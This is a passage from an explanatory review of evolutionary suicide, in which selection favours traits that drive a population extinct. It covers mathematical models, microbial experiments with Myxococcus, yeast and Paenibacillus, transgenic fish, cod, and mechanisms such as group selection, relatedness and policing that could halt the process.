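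Consumers remain abundant until shortly before the collapse. Their steady density rises from 2.1 at *s* = 0.12 to a peak of 5.2 at about *s* = 0.17, and is still 4.5 at *s* = 0.222. The resource is then at half its natural level, which is four times the level at which it would fail. At this value of *s* the steady state becomes unstable and both densities begin to swing. Many consumers eat the resource down, most of them starve, the resource recovers, and the consumers multiply again. More intensive harvesting makes the swings larger. At about *s* = 0.2238 the resource's low point reaches the failure threshold of 0.125, and beyond that value of *s* both species die out.

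The steady state at half the natural level still exists in the equations beyond the extinction boundary, so a search for disappearing steady states would miss the danger. Mathematicians call this transition to extinction a global bifurcation, because one has to follow the entire swing to see it. The harvesting intensities at which sustained swings begin and at which everything dies differ by less than 1%.

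Direct competition among consumers leaves fewer of them to share the resource, so the limit is about nineteen times higher, at about 4.28. The warning also changes, with consumer and resource densities declining steadily, without growing swings, until the sudden collapse.

Parvinen and Dieckmann have a second example with only one species, and the arithmetic there takes two lines. The density in the next generation is

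*N*ₜ₊₁ = *s*·*N*ₜ²·exp(−*N*ₜ),

where *s* is now the growth rate. A higher *s* always wins, and as it evolves upwards the population goes from a steady density to regular cycles and then to chaos. At *s* = 19.63 the largest density the population can reach is 10.6, which follows a density of 2. So large a generation is badly overcrowded, and the formula puts the next one at 0.054. This is also the Allee threshold at that growth rate. If *s* is any higher, the crash after the greatest boom lands below the threshold and the population does not recover. It reaches its highest density one generation before the crash that ends it.

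### Pathogens that fade out with their hosts

The proof of the discontinuity rule assumes that a mutant's growth rate in an empty habitat is well defined. In *Evolutionary suicide through a non-catastrophic bifurcation*, Boldin and Kisdi (2016) found a family of models in which this assumption fails and evolution does shrink a population smoothly to zero.

Their models describe a disease whose spread depends on the proportion of hosts that are infected and not on how densely the hosts live. Sexually transmitted infections come close to this, because animals seek out mates even when few are left. So do infections in herds, since a smaller herd occupies a smaller area and its members stay as close together as before. If *v′* is the virulence of a mutant strain, meaning the extra death rate it causes in infected hosts, the strain spreads at the rate

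*t*(*v′*)·(*S*/*N*) − *m* − *v′*.

Here *t* is the transmission rate, which rises with virulence, *S*/*N* is the share of hosts that are uninfected, and *m* is the hosts' ordinary death rate. In an empty habitat *S*/*N* is zero divided by zero, so the first step of the proof has no meaning. As the number of hosts falls, the uninfected share approaches a definite value instead of returning to its level in a healthy population. A mutant strain is therefore never effectively alone, because even in the last few hosts it meets the mixture of infected and uninfected animals that the resident strain has created.

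As in the body-size model, shared harm does not put the type that causes it at a disadvantage. When an infected host has fewer young, the future supply of uninfected hosts falls equally for every strain.

Selection can drive a host population extinct by making a pathogen either more or less virulent. In the more familiar case, strains become more infectious and more deadly until the hosts can no longer replace themselves. Extinction through falling virulence is harder to foresee. When a very virulent strain becomes milder, infected hosts live longer and infect more of the others, so a growing share of the population is sick and breeds poorly. In one numerical example, where infected hosts have half the normal birth rate, a strain that starts with low virulence evolves to 0.84 and the hosts survive, but one that starts above 6.25 evolves downwards, and the host population shrinks to nothing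 as virulence approaches 6.25. Boldin and Kisdi consider this route especially worrying for pathogens that have just jumped to a new host species, where the initial virulence may be high.

Mild strains don't always lead to a safe outcome either. Boldin and Kisdi raised the hosts' ordinary death rate in a sparse population from 0.01 to 0.8, as a food shortage might. A boundary then appeared at a virulence of 0.845, and mild strains evolved across it.

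Real contact rates must eventually fall when hosts are very scarce. Boldin and Kisdi accept that adding this to the model makes strict evolutionary suicide impossible without an Allee effect. The pathogen may still reduce its hosts to so few that chance events wipe them out. This resembles the deterioration in Matsuda and Abrams's model, but a limited change in the trait is enough here, whereas body size in their model has to grow without end. The exception therefore weakens the discontinuity rule less in practice than in mathematics. It does suggest where to look for other exceptions, namely in any system where rivals still affect one another just as strongly when hardly any are left.

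### Extinctions that involve other species

A species can also die out because a different species evolves. Dieckmann and Ferrière describe a predator whose feeding apparatus has to match the size of its prey. If the prey evolve away from that size, the predator catches too little and goes extinct. If its numbers decline gradually, the discontinuity rule excludes suicide, and the prey's evolution alone is responsible. The predator's evolution stalls as its numbers fall, so it cannot keep up with the prey. If the transition is abrupt, the evolution of both species may contribute to the extinction.

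Sometimes a species' evolution lets another species invade before the first one crashes, as in the three-species community that Vitale and Kisdi modelled. The first prey species initially supports so many predators that a second prey species cannot establish itself. As the first evolves to forage less, it feeds fewer predators, and their numbers fall until the second can invade. The predators then have other food, so their numbers no longer fall along with those of the first species, which crashes as it evolves to forage even less.

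*Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* adds a case in which the loss is hard to reverse. It models a predator whose young compete with a smaller species for food and whose adults eat that species. A body suited to one task is poorly suited to the other. Selection makes one life stage more and more specialised until the predator abruptly dies out. The smaller species then keeps the shared food so scarce that young predators cannot grow up, so predators with the same traits that arrive from elsewhere cannot re-establish the population.

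### What an observer would see

Whether anyone could see this kind of extinction coming depends on the mechanism. When a stable and an unstable steady state meet in a single population, Parvinen and Dieckmann expect the density to decline smoothly to some positive level before extinction. Wildlife managers tend to notice any decline, so this may prompt them to act. When the population fluctuates, the signs are larger swings or a change in the time between peaks, and a gradual decline is not a reliable signal.

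Neither a smooth decline nor growing swings identifies the outcome. A smooth decline also occurs in populations that evolution will leave smaller but safe, in populations that will drop to a lower level, and in those that deteriorate without limit. Growing swings may settle into a permanent cycle. The absence of a decline doesn't show that a population is safe either. In the consumer model, consumer numbers are within 14% of their highest steady level when the swings begin, so an observer who had watched only the consumers until then would have thought the species was doing well.

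Measuring growth at low density is more informative than counting the population. If the growth rate per head rises as the population is thinned and stays positive at every lower density, the population can recover from a drop. If growth turns negative below some density, the useful measure is how far the population is above that threshold. In the body-size model, a loss of 85% would put the original population below its threshold, but shortly before the boundary a loss of 25% is enough. One bad season could then kill the population before selection carries it across the boundary, and an observer would probably attribute the extinction to the season.

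## What experiments and field cases show

An experimenter can test whether a bad season alone killed a population by seeing whether a second population, without the trait that selection favoured, survives the same season.

Demonstrating evolutionary suicide requires evidence for three claims: that the trait spread because it helped the individuals that carried it, that its spread caused the extinction, and that the population would otherwise have survived. *Causes of maladaptation* (Brady, Bolnick and colleagues, 2019) recommends considering relative and absolute fitness together. The first two claims require both measurements, relative fitness to show that carriers outreproduce non-carriers and absolute fitness to show that carriers fail to replace themselves.

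### Cheaters among starving bacteria

The closest match comes from *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium. When food runs out, tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound called a fruiting body, and a small minority turn into hardy spores. The cells coordinate this by exchanging chemical signals, but some mutants fail to make a signal properly. When these cheaters starve on their own, they form few or no spores, but among normal cells they respond to the others' signals and form more than their share.

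In *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites* (2003), Fiegna and Velicer followed three such cheaters through repeated famines. According to *MyxoEE-2*, the laboratory's own account of the experiment, each cheater started as 1% of a well-mixed population, and one cooperating strain made up the rest. The bacteria went through five cycles, each consisting of growth in rich broth followed by five days of starvation on agar plates.

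The outcome depended on the cheater. In some mixtures, the cheaters became common and stayed common, with little effect on total numbers. In others, their increase caused a crash, after which both types persisted, only the cooperators survived, or the whole population died. The extinctions happened because cheaters don't send a signal that cells need to form spores. As cheaters replace cooperators, fewer cells send the signal, until hardly any cell of either type can form a spore and survive a famine.

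One of the cheating strains is called OC, for "obligate cheater". *Divergence of functional effects among bacterial sRNA paralogs* traces it to a normal strain that picked up 14 mutations while evolving in a nutrient-rich liquid, where spores are of no use. Live Science's *Starving Bacteria Cooperate to Make 'Superstrain'*, a news report on the follow-up work, says that most mixtures of cheaters and cooperators died out entirely. In one mixture, though, a descendant of OC, which the researchers named Phoenix, regained the ability to form spores through a single mutation. Phoenix produced more spores than either original strain and displaced the original cooperator, and OC could not cheat on it. The same bacteria under the same treatment could therefore die out or recover, depending on whether a lucky mutation occurred in time.

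For the mixtures that died out, the evidence supports all three claims: the cheaters gained by exploiting others, their increase caused the crash, and cooperators on their own form spores under the same conditions. But the researchers introduced the cheaters, so the experiment does not show how often selection would produce such strains where famines are common. It also tested one large step across the viability boundary, from a strain that forms spores to one that barely can, whereas most models assume a long series of small steps. The researchers also mixed the populations thoroughly, which removed any protection that spatial separation might have given.

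Some extinctions in this species don't involve a cheater. In *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, Fiegna and Velicer (2005) starved nine strains in every possible pair. The strains came from widely separated places, and each forms spores well alone. Most pairs included at least one strain that strongly harmed its partner. In a majority of pairs, mutual harm lowered total spore production, in some cases to zero. These populations died because two established strains met and harmed each other. No trait had spread through either strain, so the first claim does not hold here.

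### Yeast with little margin for error

Baker's yeast can live on sucrose by making an enzyme, invertase, that splits it into glucose and fructose. About 99% of these sugars drift away to other cells, leaving 1% for the cell that made the enzyme. Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, mixed normal yeast with cheaters that lack the invertase gene and so avoid the burden of making the enzyme. Every day they diluted each culture 667-fold into fresh medium, so the cells had to multiply 667-fold in a day to maintain their numbers. Sparse cultures cannot split enough sucrose to do this, so the yeast has an Allee effect.

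The cheaters spread, but the population survived. It settled at 57,800 cells per microlitre, 3% below the 59,600 that cooperators reach alone, although only 8.6% of the cells still carried the cooperative gene.

This happens because each cooperator keeps 1% of the glucose it produces. In a crowded culture, glucose is plentiful and cheaters grow faster because they don't use energy to make the enzyme. In a sparse culture, glucose is scarce and cooperators grow faster because they have their own small supply. So once the spread of cheaters has made glucose scarce, cheaters start to grow more slowly than cooperators. In the body-size model, lower density harmed every type equally and selection never reversed, but here the 1% was enough to reverse it before the population collapsed.

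Sanchez and Gore then made conditions harsher, with six cultures of each kind in every test.

| | Cooperators alone | Cooperators with cheaters |
|---|---|---|
| Steady density (cells per microlitre) | 59,600 | 57,800 |
| Cooperators among them | 59,600 | about 5,000 |
| One day of 32,000-fold dilution | 6 of 6 survived | 0 of 6 survived |
| Sudden, lasting change to 1,739-fold dilution | 6 of 6 survived | 1 of 6 survived |
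| Same change in two steps, ten days apart | 6 of 6 survived | 6 of 6 survived |

The pure and mixed cultures had nearly the same total density, but the pure ones had twelve times as many cooperators, the cells that could make food. A 32,000-fold dilution left the pure cultures with about two cooperators per microlitre and the mixed ones with about one in every six microlitres. With cheaters present, the largest one-day dilution that a population could survive was about a fifth as large. Gradual change was less dangerous because the share of cooperators had time to rise between steps.

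The mixed cultures survived under steady conditions, and pure cultures survived the shock, so the extinctions required both the cheaters and the shock. This is good evidence for something weaker than evolutionary suicide in the strict sense, and perhaps more common, in which selection uses up a population's margin of safety and an outside shock then drives it extinct.

They also found that cultures that started too sparse died out while their share of cooperators was rising. Cooperators were gaining because the cultures were already too sparse, and more cooperators at the start might have saved them. Someone who saw only the rise in cooperation and the extinction that followed might wrongly conclude that cooperation caused it.

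Another difficulty with longer experiments is that the organisms keep mutating. *Putting theory to the test* (2024) compared a mathematical model with bacteria in a chemostat, a vessel with a constant inflow of food and outflow of cells. The cheaters lacked an enzyme that the cooperators supplied. The replicates departed from the model's predictions, and the model matched them only when the researchers added a new, faster-growing mutant to it. The added mutant was an improved cheater descended from the original cheater in two replicates, a new cheater descended from the cooperators in one, and an improved cooperator in one. These mutants were a conjecture at that stage, and the researchers then looked for them in the cultures. An experiment that starts with two types may soon contain three or four, and the new types can determine the outcome.

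### Bacteria that acidify their own surroundings

A population can also destroy itself without any change in its traits. Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018), in *Ecological suicide in microbes*, grew the soil bacterium *Paenibacillus* in a medium with 1% glucose. As the cells fed, they released acids that lowered the medium's pH from neutral to about 4, a level the bacteria cannot tolerate. After 24 hours the researchers found no living cells.

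To check that the acid was responsible, they added phosphate buffer, which resists changes in acidity. At a concentration of 10 millimolar the bacteria died, at 14 they died more slowly, and at 100 they survived. At 26 millimolar the result depended on the starting density, and crowded cultures died while sparse ones grew. This is the reverse of an Allee effect, in which sparse populations do worse. Hindering the bacteria's growth could therefore save them, as happened with less sugar and with moderate doses of salt, alcohol or the antibiotic kanamycin. When cultures were diluted daily into fresh medium at intermediate buffering, high density one day tended to lead to low density the next, and vice versa, so numbers oscillated with only one species present.

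Other bacteria do the same. Ratzke and colleagues measured how strongly 119 soil strains changed the acidity of their medium, then tested the strongest. Of the 21 strains with reported results, 5 died with little buffer but grew with more, 4 grew less well with little buffer, 11 showed no clear difference and 1 did better. The 5 that died are about a quarter of the strains tested but only 4% of the original 119. The medium was also rich in sugar and urea, so neither figure estimates how common self-poisoning is in soil. *Modifying and reacting to the environmental pH can drive bacterial interactions* reports that *Pseudomonas veronii* poisons itself by making its medium too alkaline, and that buffer saves it too.

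Ratzke and colleagues call this ecological suicide. Their experiments establish one requirement for evolutionary suicide, that a population consisting entirely of these bacteria dies under these conditions. They don't show whether selection made the bacteria that way, because each culture contained a single strain, so no strain could compete with another or spread at its expense. The researchers speculate that fast sugar use may benefit the individual cell while it ruins the population, in which case ecological suicide could be the end product of evolutionary suicide.

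A direct test would add a few cells of a strain that uses sugar quickly to a culture of one that uses it slowly and survives, then count both types to see whether the faster strain takes over and then kills the culture. Suitable strains may exist. Ratzke and colleagues mention several species of *Burkholderia* in which normal cells sense how crowded they are and change their metabolism in time, while mutants that have lost this sense poison themselves. An experiment would still need to show that such a mutant can outcompete normal cells before the poison builds up.

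There is some evidence that adaptation can make population crashes more frequent. Maddamsetti and Bower-Bir (2018), in *Parallels and promising directions*, mention an experiment by Michael Travisano and colleagues in which bacterial populations crashed more and more often as they adapted to a stressful environment.

### The Trojan gene

In the best-known animal case, which involves genetically modified fish, extinction has occurred only in a model. William Muir and Richard Howard (1999), in *Possible ecological risks of transgenic organism release when transgenes affect mating success*, asked what would happen if fish with an added growth-hormone gene escaped into the wild. In medaka, a small Japanese fish, they found that large males got about four times as many matings as small ones, but young fish with the added gene were roughly 30% less likely to survive to maturity. In a model based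 on these measurements, a gene that makes males large would spread because large males mate more, lowering survival across the whole population. With 60 modified fish released among 60,000 wild ones, the model predicted extinction in about 40 generations. Muir and Howard called this the Trojan gene effect.

Howard, DeWoody and Muir (2004), in *Transgenic male mating advantage provides opportunity for Trojan gene effect in a fish*, found that males carrying a salmon growth-hormone gene had an overwhelming mating advantage. Wild-type males still fertilised some of the eggs by using alternative tactics. When the researchers included these tactics in the model, the gene spread more slowly but the predicted outcome was the same.

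The first claim, that the trait helps its bearers, therefore rests partly on measurement. The second and third rest on the model, especially its assumption that nothing makes up for the lower survival. If survival in a wild population that exactly replaces itself fell permanently to 70% of its former value, each generation would be 70% as large as the last, and 60,000 fish would dwindle to less than one in 31 generations. But if a thinner population leaves more food for each young fish, survival may recover. It would have to rise by 43% to cancel the loss, and the population would then settle at a lower number. Measurements of mating and survival in crowded tanks do not show whether survival would rise that much.

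Howard, Rohrer and colleagues (2015) later tested the forecasting method in *Mate competition and evolutionary outcomes in genetically modified zebrafish*, using fish with a gene for a red fluorescent protein. Wild-type males drove the red males away and fathered 2.5 times as many young, so the researchers predicted that the gene would disappear. They followed 18 populations for 15 generations, sampling more than 18,500 fish, and the red type vanished from all but one population. Measured mating success can evidently predict whether a gene will spread. But because this gene was declining, it never put the populations at risk, and the study did not test whether a gene's spread can drive a population extinct.

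A growth-hormone gene does not always help males mate. Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2011) let modified coho salmon from a hatchery compete with wild-reared males in semi-natural streams, and the wild-reared males outcompeted them. Hatchery rearing may explain some of the difference, but the medaka result still cannot be assumed to hold for other fish.

### Fish that mature early under heavy fishing

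Fishing favours fish that breed early. Suppose that nets take 60% of a stock every year. A fish that matures at age six instead of three has to survive three more years of fishing before it can breed, and only about 6% would. Selection would therefore favour early maturity even if early breeders were small and laid few eggs.

Northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador fit this pattern. The stock collapsed around 1990, and Canada closed the fishery in 1992. Olsen and colleagues (2004), in *Maturation trends indicative of rapid evolution preceded the collapse of northern cod*, found that the fish had been maturing at ever younger ages and smaller sizes in the decades before the collapse. Fish can also mature early because they grow faster when they have fewer competitors, but the trend remained after the analysis accounted for this, which strongly suggests genetic change. Han and colleagues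 (2025) reported genomic evidence of evolution under fishing in eastern Baltic cod.

*Sustaining fisheries yields over evolutionary time scales* (Conover and Munch, 2002) reports an experiment that supports the mechanism. Conover and Munch kept populations of Atlantic silverside, a small coastal fish, and removed the largest adults from some, the smallest from others and a random selection from the rest. Within four generations, the populations that lost their largest fish had evolved slower growth and gave a lower yield than those with random removal.

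This is good evidence that fishing changes inherited traits and that the change can make a stock less productive. It does not establish the third claim, which evolutionary suicide also requires. Fishing was killing the cod, and a stock that still matured at age six would probably have collapsed sooner. While fishing continues, early maturity may be closer to evolutionary rescue. It becomes a danger after fishing stops, if small, early breeders produce too few young for the stock to rebuild. Linking the cod collapse to selection would require evidence that a late-maturing stock could have withstood the same catches, and the trend in maturity is not evidence of that.

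### Self-fertilising plants and large mammals

Jablonski (2017), in *Approaches to Macroevolution*, lists several traits that selection on individuals may favour even though they make a species more likely to go extinct. They include self-fertilisation in plants, asexual reproduction in animals and large body size in mammals. He suggests that such cases may be worth re-examining as possible evolutionary suicides.

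Self-fertilisation has the clearest individual advantage. For each seed it produces, a plant that crosses with others passes on an average of two sets of its genes, one in the seed and one through pollen that fertilises another plant's seed. A plant that fertilises its own seeds but still exports pollen passes on three, because each of its seeds carries two sets of its genes. A gene for self-fertilisation therefore spreads unless inbreeding makes self-fertilised seeds less than half as successful as crossed ones.

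The harm appears later, because a selfing lineage has less genetic variation for adapting to new conditions. In *Species Selection Maintains Self-Incompatibility*, Goldberg and colleagues (2010) estimated from the family tree of the nightshades that lineages that can fertilise themselves go extinct more often than those that cannot. The estimate comes from the branching pattern of living species, since the extinct ones left little direct record. If it is right, selfing raises the risk of extinction over very long periods. It is not evidence that some level of selfing makes a population die out in a stable environment. A selfing species that dies out because the climate changes has adapted too slowly, which is the ordinary explanation of extinction.

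It is doubtful that selection steadily favoured larger size in mammals. Their average size has increased since they first appeared, but Jablonski reports that the best explanation for mammals as a whole is simpler. They started near the smallest size at which a mammal can live, so lineages that changed at random had more room to grow than to shrink. The most common size has stayed small throughout and is about 100 grams today. In a study of the two main groups of hoofed mammals in Europe and North America, the largest species became larger over time, but sizes generally did not increase within lineages. The trend came mostly from which species split and which died out. Selection among individuals may still have favoured larger size in particular groups, and large mammals may be more prone to extinction, but showing evolutionary suicide would require evidence of both in the same lineage.

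### Why the cause is hard to establish in nature

Fossils show what animals looked like and roughly when they disappeared, but seldom whether the larger animals within a population were leaving more young than the smaller ones. The first claim depends on that. Jablonski points out that very different processes can produce the same trend, and a statistical model that fits the trend may not identify the process. Haldane's examples of fossil animals with enormous horns therefore remain uncertain.

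Timing also makes evolutionary suicide hard to identify in fossils. The yeast experiments covered about 50 generations in five days, and some *Myxococcus* populations died out within five famines. A single layer of fossils can mix remains from centuries or more, so a takeover and crash that fast would look like an abrupt disappearance. If the decline were slower, it would be hard to tell whether it ended through chance events or because the population reached a viability boundary.

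Researchers can measure which members of a living species breed, but they rarely have a comparable population without the trait. Brady and colleagues separate three sources of maladaptation, or poor fit to the environment: the population's traits change, the environment changes, or the two alter each other. Evolutionary suicide is the third kind, but outside the laboratory all three usually operate together. A biologist who suspects evolutionary suicide must also either intervene, which spoils the test, or watch the population die. Biologists may also be in the habit of looking for adaptation instead. Brady and colleagues counted fewer than 40 studies a year that mention maladaptation, against hundreds that mention adaptation.

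Social insects offer the nearest thing to a natural experiment, because one species has many colonies and some of them fail. *Allopatric divergence of cooperators confers cheating resistance* (Schaal, Yu and colleagues, 2022) compares the crashes in *Myxococcus* to the collapse of African honeybee colonies caused by parasites of the bees' own species. When a honeybee colony collapses, though, the species can continue in the others.

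### Whether laboratory cheaters would succeed in the wild

Schaal and colleagues recently mixed a *Myxococcus* cheater that exploits its own laboratory ancestor with cooperators from natural populations. The cheater failed to exploit any of them, which they attribute to antagonism between the strains that was not specific to cheaters. Fiegna and Velicer had also found strong antagonism when they mixed natural strains. A mutant that could destroy its parent population may therefore fail to spread in neighbouring ones.

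*Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* (2024) varied how well fed cheaters and cooperators were before they starved together, and found that this affected whether cheating gave any advantage. The size of each population crash also matters. *Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits* (2026) let either a small or a larger fraction of a *Myxococcus* population through to each new round. When only a few cells got through, selection produced uniform populations of robust cooperators. When more got through, exploiters and cooperators coexisted.

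These findings don't overturn the earlier extinction results, but they narrow the conditions under which we should expect extinction: victims closely related to the cheater, enough food beforehand, and regular mixing. The *Myxococcus* experiments are good evidence that selection can drive a living population extinct, and the yeast experiments are good evidence that it can remove a population's resilience while hardly changing its size. The evidence from nature is much weaker. For cod, selfing plants and large mammals, at least one of the three claims is missing or rests on inference, and none is an established case of evolutionary suicide.

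## How to look for forces that could stop it

Selection among individuals can ruin a population, yet most species biologists study have persisted for a very long time. Part of the explanation may be that biologists see only the survivors. Suppose a thousand species start out under ruinous selection and some force stops it in a hundred of them. Once the other nine hundred have died out, a biologist would find such a force in every remaining species and might conclude that nearly all species have one. The persistence of old species is therefore weak evidence that something will stop ruinous selection in a population where the competition is new. In their review of the tragedy of the commons in biology, Rankin and colleagues leave it as a central open question how often living things resolve such conflicts and how often they drive themselves extinct.

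Harm that falls equally on every type does not slow the spread of the type that causes it. Most of the brakes biologists have proposed therefore work by making more of the harm fall on the individuals responsible, their relatives, or their local population.

### Selection among populations

If a species lives in many populations, the ones whose members compete most ruinously may die out, and migrants from more restrained populations may take their places. For this to protect the species, four conditions have to hold:

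- There are many separate populations, and they differ in the harmful trait.
- The ruin stays local, so that one population's collapse does not bring down the others.
- Survivors refill the empty places and bring their restraint with them.
- Populations die and are replaced fast enough to outpace selection within each of them.

The biologist John Maynard Smith later reduced this comparison of speeds to the number of restrained populations that a selfish type takes over before its own population dies out. Suppose a population with the selfish type sends a successful invader into a restrained population once every 100 generations. If the selfish population collapses after 50 generations, it converts half a population on average, and the selfish type becomes rarer. If it lasts 500 generations, it converts five, and the type spreads through the species. A trait that kills populations slowly is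 therefore harder to remove through extinction than one that kills them quickly.

Evolutionary suicide is a difficult case for the same reason. A population that is still dense just short of the boundary can keep sending out migrants, and most of the penalty comes only when it collapses.

Biologists argued for decades about whether selection among groups matters in nature. In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals limit their own breeding to avoid exhausting their food, because groups that did not had starved. Maynard Smith and George Williams objected that an animal that ignores the limit leaves more young than its neighbours, so restraint should disappear within a group before the group starves. *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community* credits both with the argument that rapacious types displace prudent ones even though the group suffers.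 Williams also pointed out that much apparent restraint serves the individual. For example, a bird that lays fewer eggs may raise more chicks.

The objection is about relative speed, since nobody denied that groups can die out. Mirsky, an editor at *Scientific American*, quotes a rule of thumb from two later defenders of group selection, David Sloan Wilson and E. O. Wilson: "Selfishness beats altruism within groups. Altruistic groups beat selfish groups." Both effects can occur in the same species, and the rule leaves open which is stronger.

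### Replacement by other species

The replacement can also come from a different species. Rankin, López-Sepulcre and colleagues (2007), in *Species-level selection reduces selfishness through competitive exclusion*, modelled animals that divide their energy between fighting one another and breeding. An individual that puts a share *z′* into fighting, where the average is *z*, does better or worse than the others by the factor

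(*z′*/*z*)^*a* · (1 − *c*·*z′*).

The first part is its gain from outfighting its rivals, and *a* measures how much extra fighting increases that gain. The second is the harm to the fighter itself, such as injuries. Fighting also lowers the whole population's reproduction, but that loss is shared, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

Selection raises *z* until the gain from a little more fighting, *a*/*z*, equals the personal loss, *c*/(1 − *c*·*z*). Solving for *z* gives

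*z* = *a*/(*c*·(1 + *a*)).

With *a* = 0.1 and *c* = 1, animals end up putting one eleventh of their energy into fighting. If the species has its food to itself, the equations give a density only about 9% lower than without fighting. But if a second species that does not fight shares the food, the second species drives the first extinct before fighting reaches that level.

Rankin and colleagues then simulated communities of species that differed in *a* and could split into new species or die out. When each species evolved in isolation, extinctions roughly halved the median value of *a* among the survivors. Competition among species halved it again. The result doesn't require kinship or groups within a species.

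This process leaves fewer selfish species, but it does not restrain selection within any of them. It is also slow. Jablonski notes that rates of change tend to fall at each higher level of the biological hierarchy, from genes to organisms to species. He argues that sorting among species is generally too slow to build a complex trait such as a wing, though it can determine how many winged species there are. The same reasoning suggests that sorting can determine how common ruinous competition is without saving any particular species from it.

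### Restraint in viruses and soil microbes

Viruses reproduce fast enough for researchers to watch selection within and among populations at once. Kerr and colleagues (2006) kept the bacterium *Escherichia coli* and T4, a virus that kills it, in a large network of small populations, and varied how both migrated between them. Two kinds of virus evolved, rapacious and prudent. Rapacious viruses displaced prudent ones when both shared the same bacteria, but prudent viruses were more productive on their own. Prudent viruses came to dominate when migration was spatially restricted, and rapacious ones did when it was unrestricted.

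A rapacious virus bears more of the damage it does when migration is restricted, because it stays near the bacteria it has already depleted. Unrestricted migration keeps bringing it into contact with prudent viruses and the bacteria they have spared. The experiment is good evidence that the pattern of migration alone can determine whether restraint or ruinous competition prevails. Bashey (2007) adds that the viruses showed restraint by infecting fewer hosts rather than by exploiting each host more gently, so the experiment does not show that every kind of restraint would evolve.

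Abs, Leman and Ferrière (2020), in *A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation*, examined a case in which the alternative to cooperation is extinction. Soil microbes release enzymes that break down dead plant matter into food that any nearby cell can absorb. Each cell invests a share *φ* of what it absorbs in enzymes and uses the rest to grow. At a single well-mixed site, a mutant that invests *φ′* has the growth rate

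(1 − *φ′*)·*u* − *d*,

where *u* is the growth its food would allow if it made no enzymes, and *d* is the death rate. Everyone at the site eats the same food, so *u* is the same for all. At a steady density, the residents' births balance their deaths, which means that *u* = *d*/(1 − *φ*). The selection gradient is therefore −*d*/(1 − *φ*), a negative number at every level of investment. If residents invest 50%, a mutant that invests 45% outgrows them by a tenth of the death rate.

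Cooperation erodes in this way until the cells make too little enzyme to feed themselves. Abs and colleagues simulated a site that supports about ten cells. Populations that could not mutate tended to persist for the whole simulation, while most of the ten populations that could mutate died out.

They then linked 100 sites in a square grid. A new cell may move to a neighbouring site if that site is empty, or if a small disturbance has just killed the cells there. Different strains therefore never share a site. Each strain lives on the food that its own enzymes release, plus whatever seeps in from neighbouring sites. If little seeps in, a strain that makes less enzyme goes hungry and sends out fewer colonists, so selection can favour more cooperation. When they cut the seepage rate a hundredfold, the stable investment in enzymes rose from about 2% to about 20%.

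Linking the sites in a grid protects cooperation only while strains stay apart and most of the benefit stays with the strain that produced it. When food seeps quickly between sites, selection pushes enzyme production towards zero. If migrating cells could settle among the cells of another strain, any strain that made slightly less enzyme than its neighbours would spread across the whole grid, and the species would evolve to extinction just as it does at a single site.

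Earlier studies often tested for such protection by pitting cooperators against mutants that made no enzyme. Abs and colleagues argue that a mutant that makes slightly less enzyme is less affected by the harm it does, so a population that resists mutants that make none may still lose cooperation in small steps.

### Relatedness, policing and personal costs

Some forces limit competition within a group or population, and the model of fighting shows how. In 1995, the biologist Steven Frank studied the case where *a* is 1, so an individual's share of the food is proportional to its fighting, and where fighting does the individual no direct harm. Among unrelated individuals, selection increases fighting until no energy is left for breeding, and the population collapses.

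Relatedness changes the result because relatives tend to share the trait, so an individual that fights more will usually live in a group that fights more and bear part of the damage. If *r* is the relatedness within groups, selection stops where (1 − *r*)/*z* = *r*/(1 − *z*), which gives *z* = 1 − *r*. Full siblings, with *r* = 0.5, would put half their energy into fighting, and genetically identical groupmates, with *r* = 1, would not fight.

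Vigneux, Bashey and colleagues describe the long-standing idea that related parasites should exploit a shared host prudently and unrelated ones should overexploit it. But Lively (2009) points to models in which relatedness makes an infection worse for the host. Related parasites may waste less effort on poisoning one another, or may cooperate to gather scarce nutrients such as iron. Relatedness favours restraint towards relatives, so it protects a shared resource only where relatives would harm one another by overusing it.

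Policing reduces the gain from selfish behaviour. In honeybee colonies, workers eat most of the eggs that other workers lay, so a worker gains little by laying. Workers have a genetic interest in eating these eggs because the queen mates with many males, which makes a worker about twice as closely related to the queen's sons as to a typical fellow worker's sons. In the formula, policing lowers *a*. With a personal cost of *c* = 1, lowering *a* from 1 to 0.1 reduces fighting from 50% of each animal's energy to 9%.

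Rankin and colleagues list other examples in their review. Some sea slugs, which are both male and female, prefer to mate as the female and punish partners that refuse to mate as the male. Within a single body, genes that gain nothing from a selfish gene's unfair spread can evolve to suppress it. In each case the enforcers benefit from enforcing and can reach the offender, but many species have no comparable enforcement.

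Diminishing returns alone slow escalation but don't stop it. If *a* is 0.1, doubling one's fighting increases one's share of the food by only 7%, but if fighting more has no drawback for the fighter, even that small gain favours a little more fighting at every level. Escalation stops when the drawback is as large as the shrinking gain, or when the gain turns negative as numbers fall, which is what saved the yeast cultures.

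### Cannibalism and dormancy

A trait can also prevent evolutionary suicide by accident. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* (2019) compares predators that eat their own young with predators that do not. As before, the young compete for food with the smaller species that the adults eat. Without cannibalism, the adults keep the smaller species rare, so the young find plenty of food and grow up quickly. The adults then become crowded and compete fiercely for prey, so selection improves their hunting at the expense of the young's ability to feed, until the population abruptly dies out.

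Cannibal adults divide their attacks between their own young and the smaller species, so the smaller species becomes more common. The young then have less food, which leads selection to favour their ability to feed, and evolution stops short of the boundary. In another version of the model, adults also eat the young's food and have driven the smaller species out. If they aren't cannibals, they then have nothing to hunt and lose the ability to do so, which lets the smaller species return and displace them. Cannibals still hunt their own young, so they remain able to repel the smaller species.

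A little cannibalism may not be enough to protect the predator. For some settings, evolution stops so close to the boundary that a disturbance or one large mutation would push the predator across it. A tester therefore has to check how close to the boundary evolution stops, as well as whether it stops.

Dormancy instead keeps part of the population out of the competition. *A stochastic adaptive dynamics model for bacterial populations* (Blath, Paul and Tóbiás, 2023) builds on an earlier model in which bacteria pass genes directly to other living cells. A gene can spread this way even if it lowers its carriers' birth rate, and in the earlier model this could end in evolutionary suicide. The 2023 model adds cells that become dormant when crowded. Dormant cells neither compete nor pick up genes, and they can wake after the active population has crashed.

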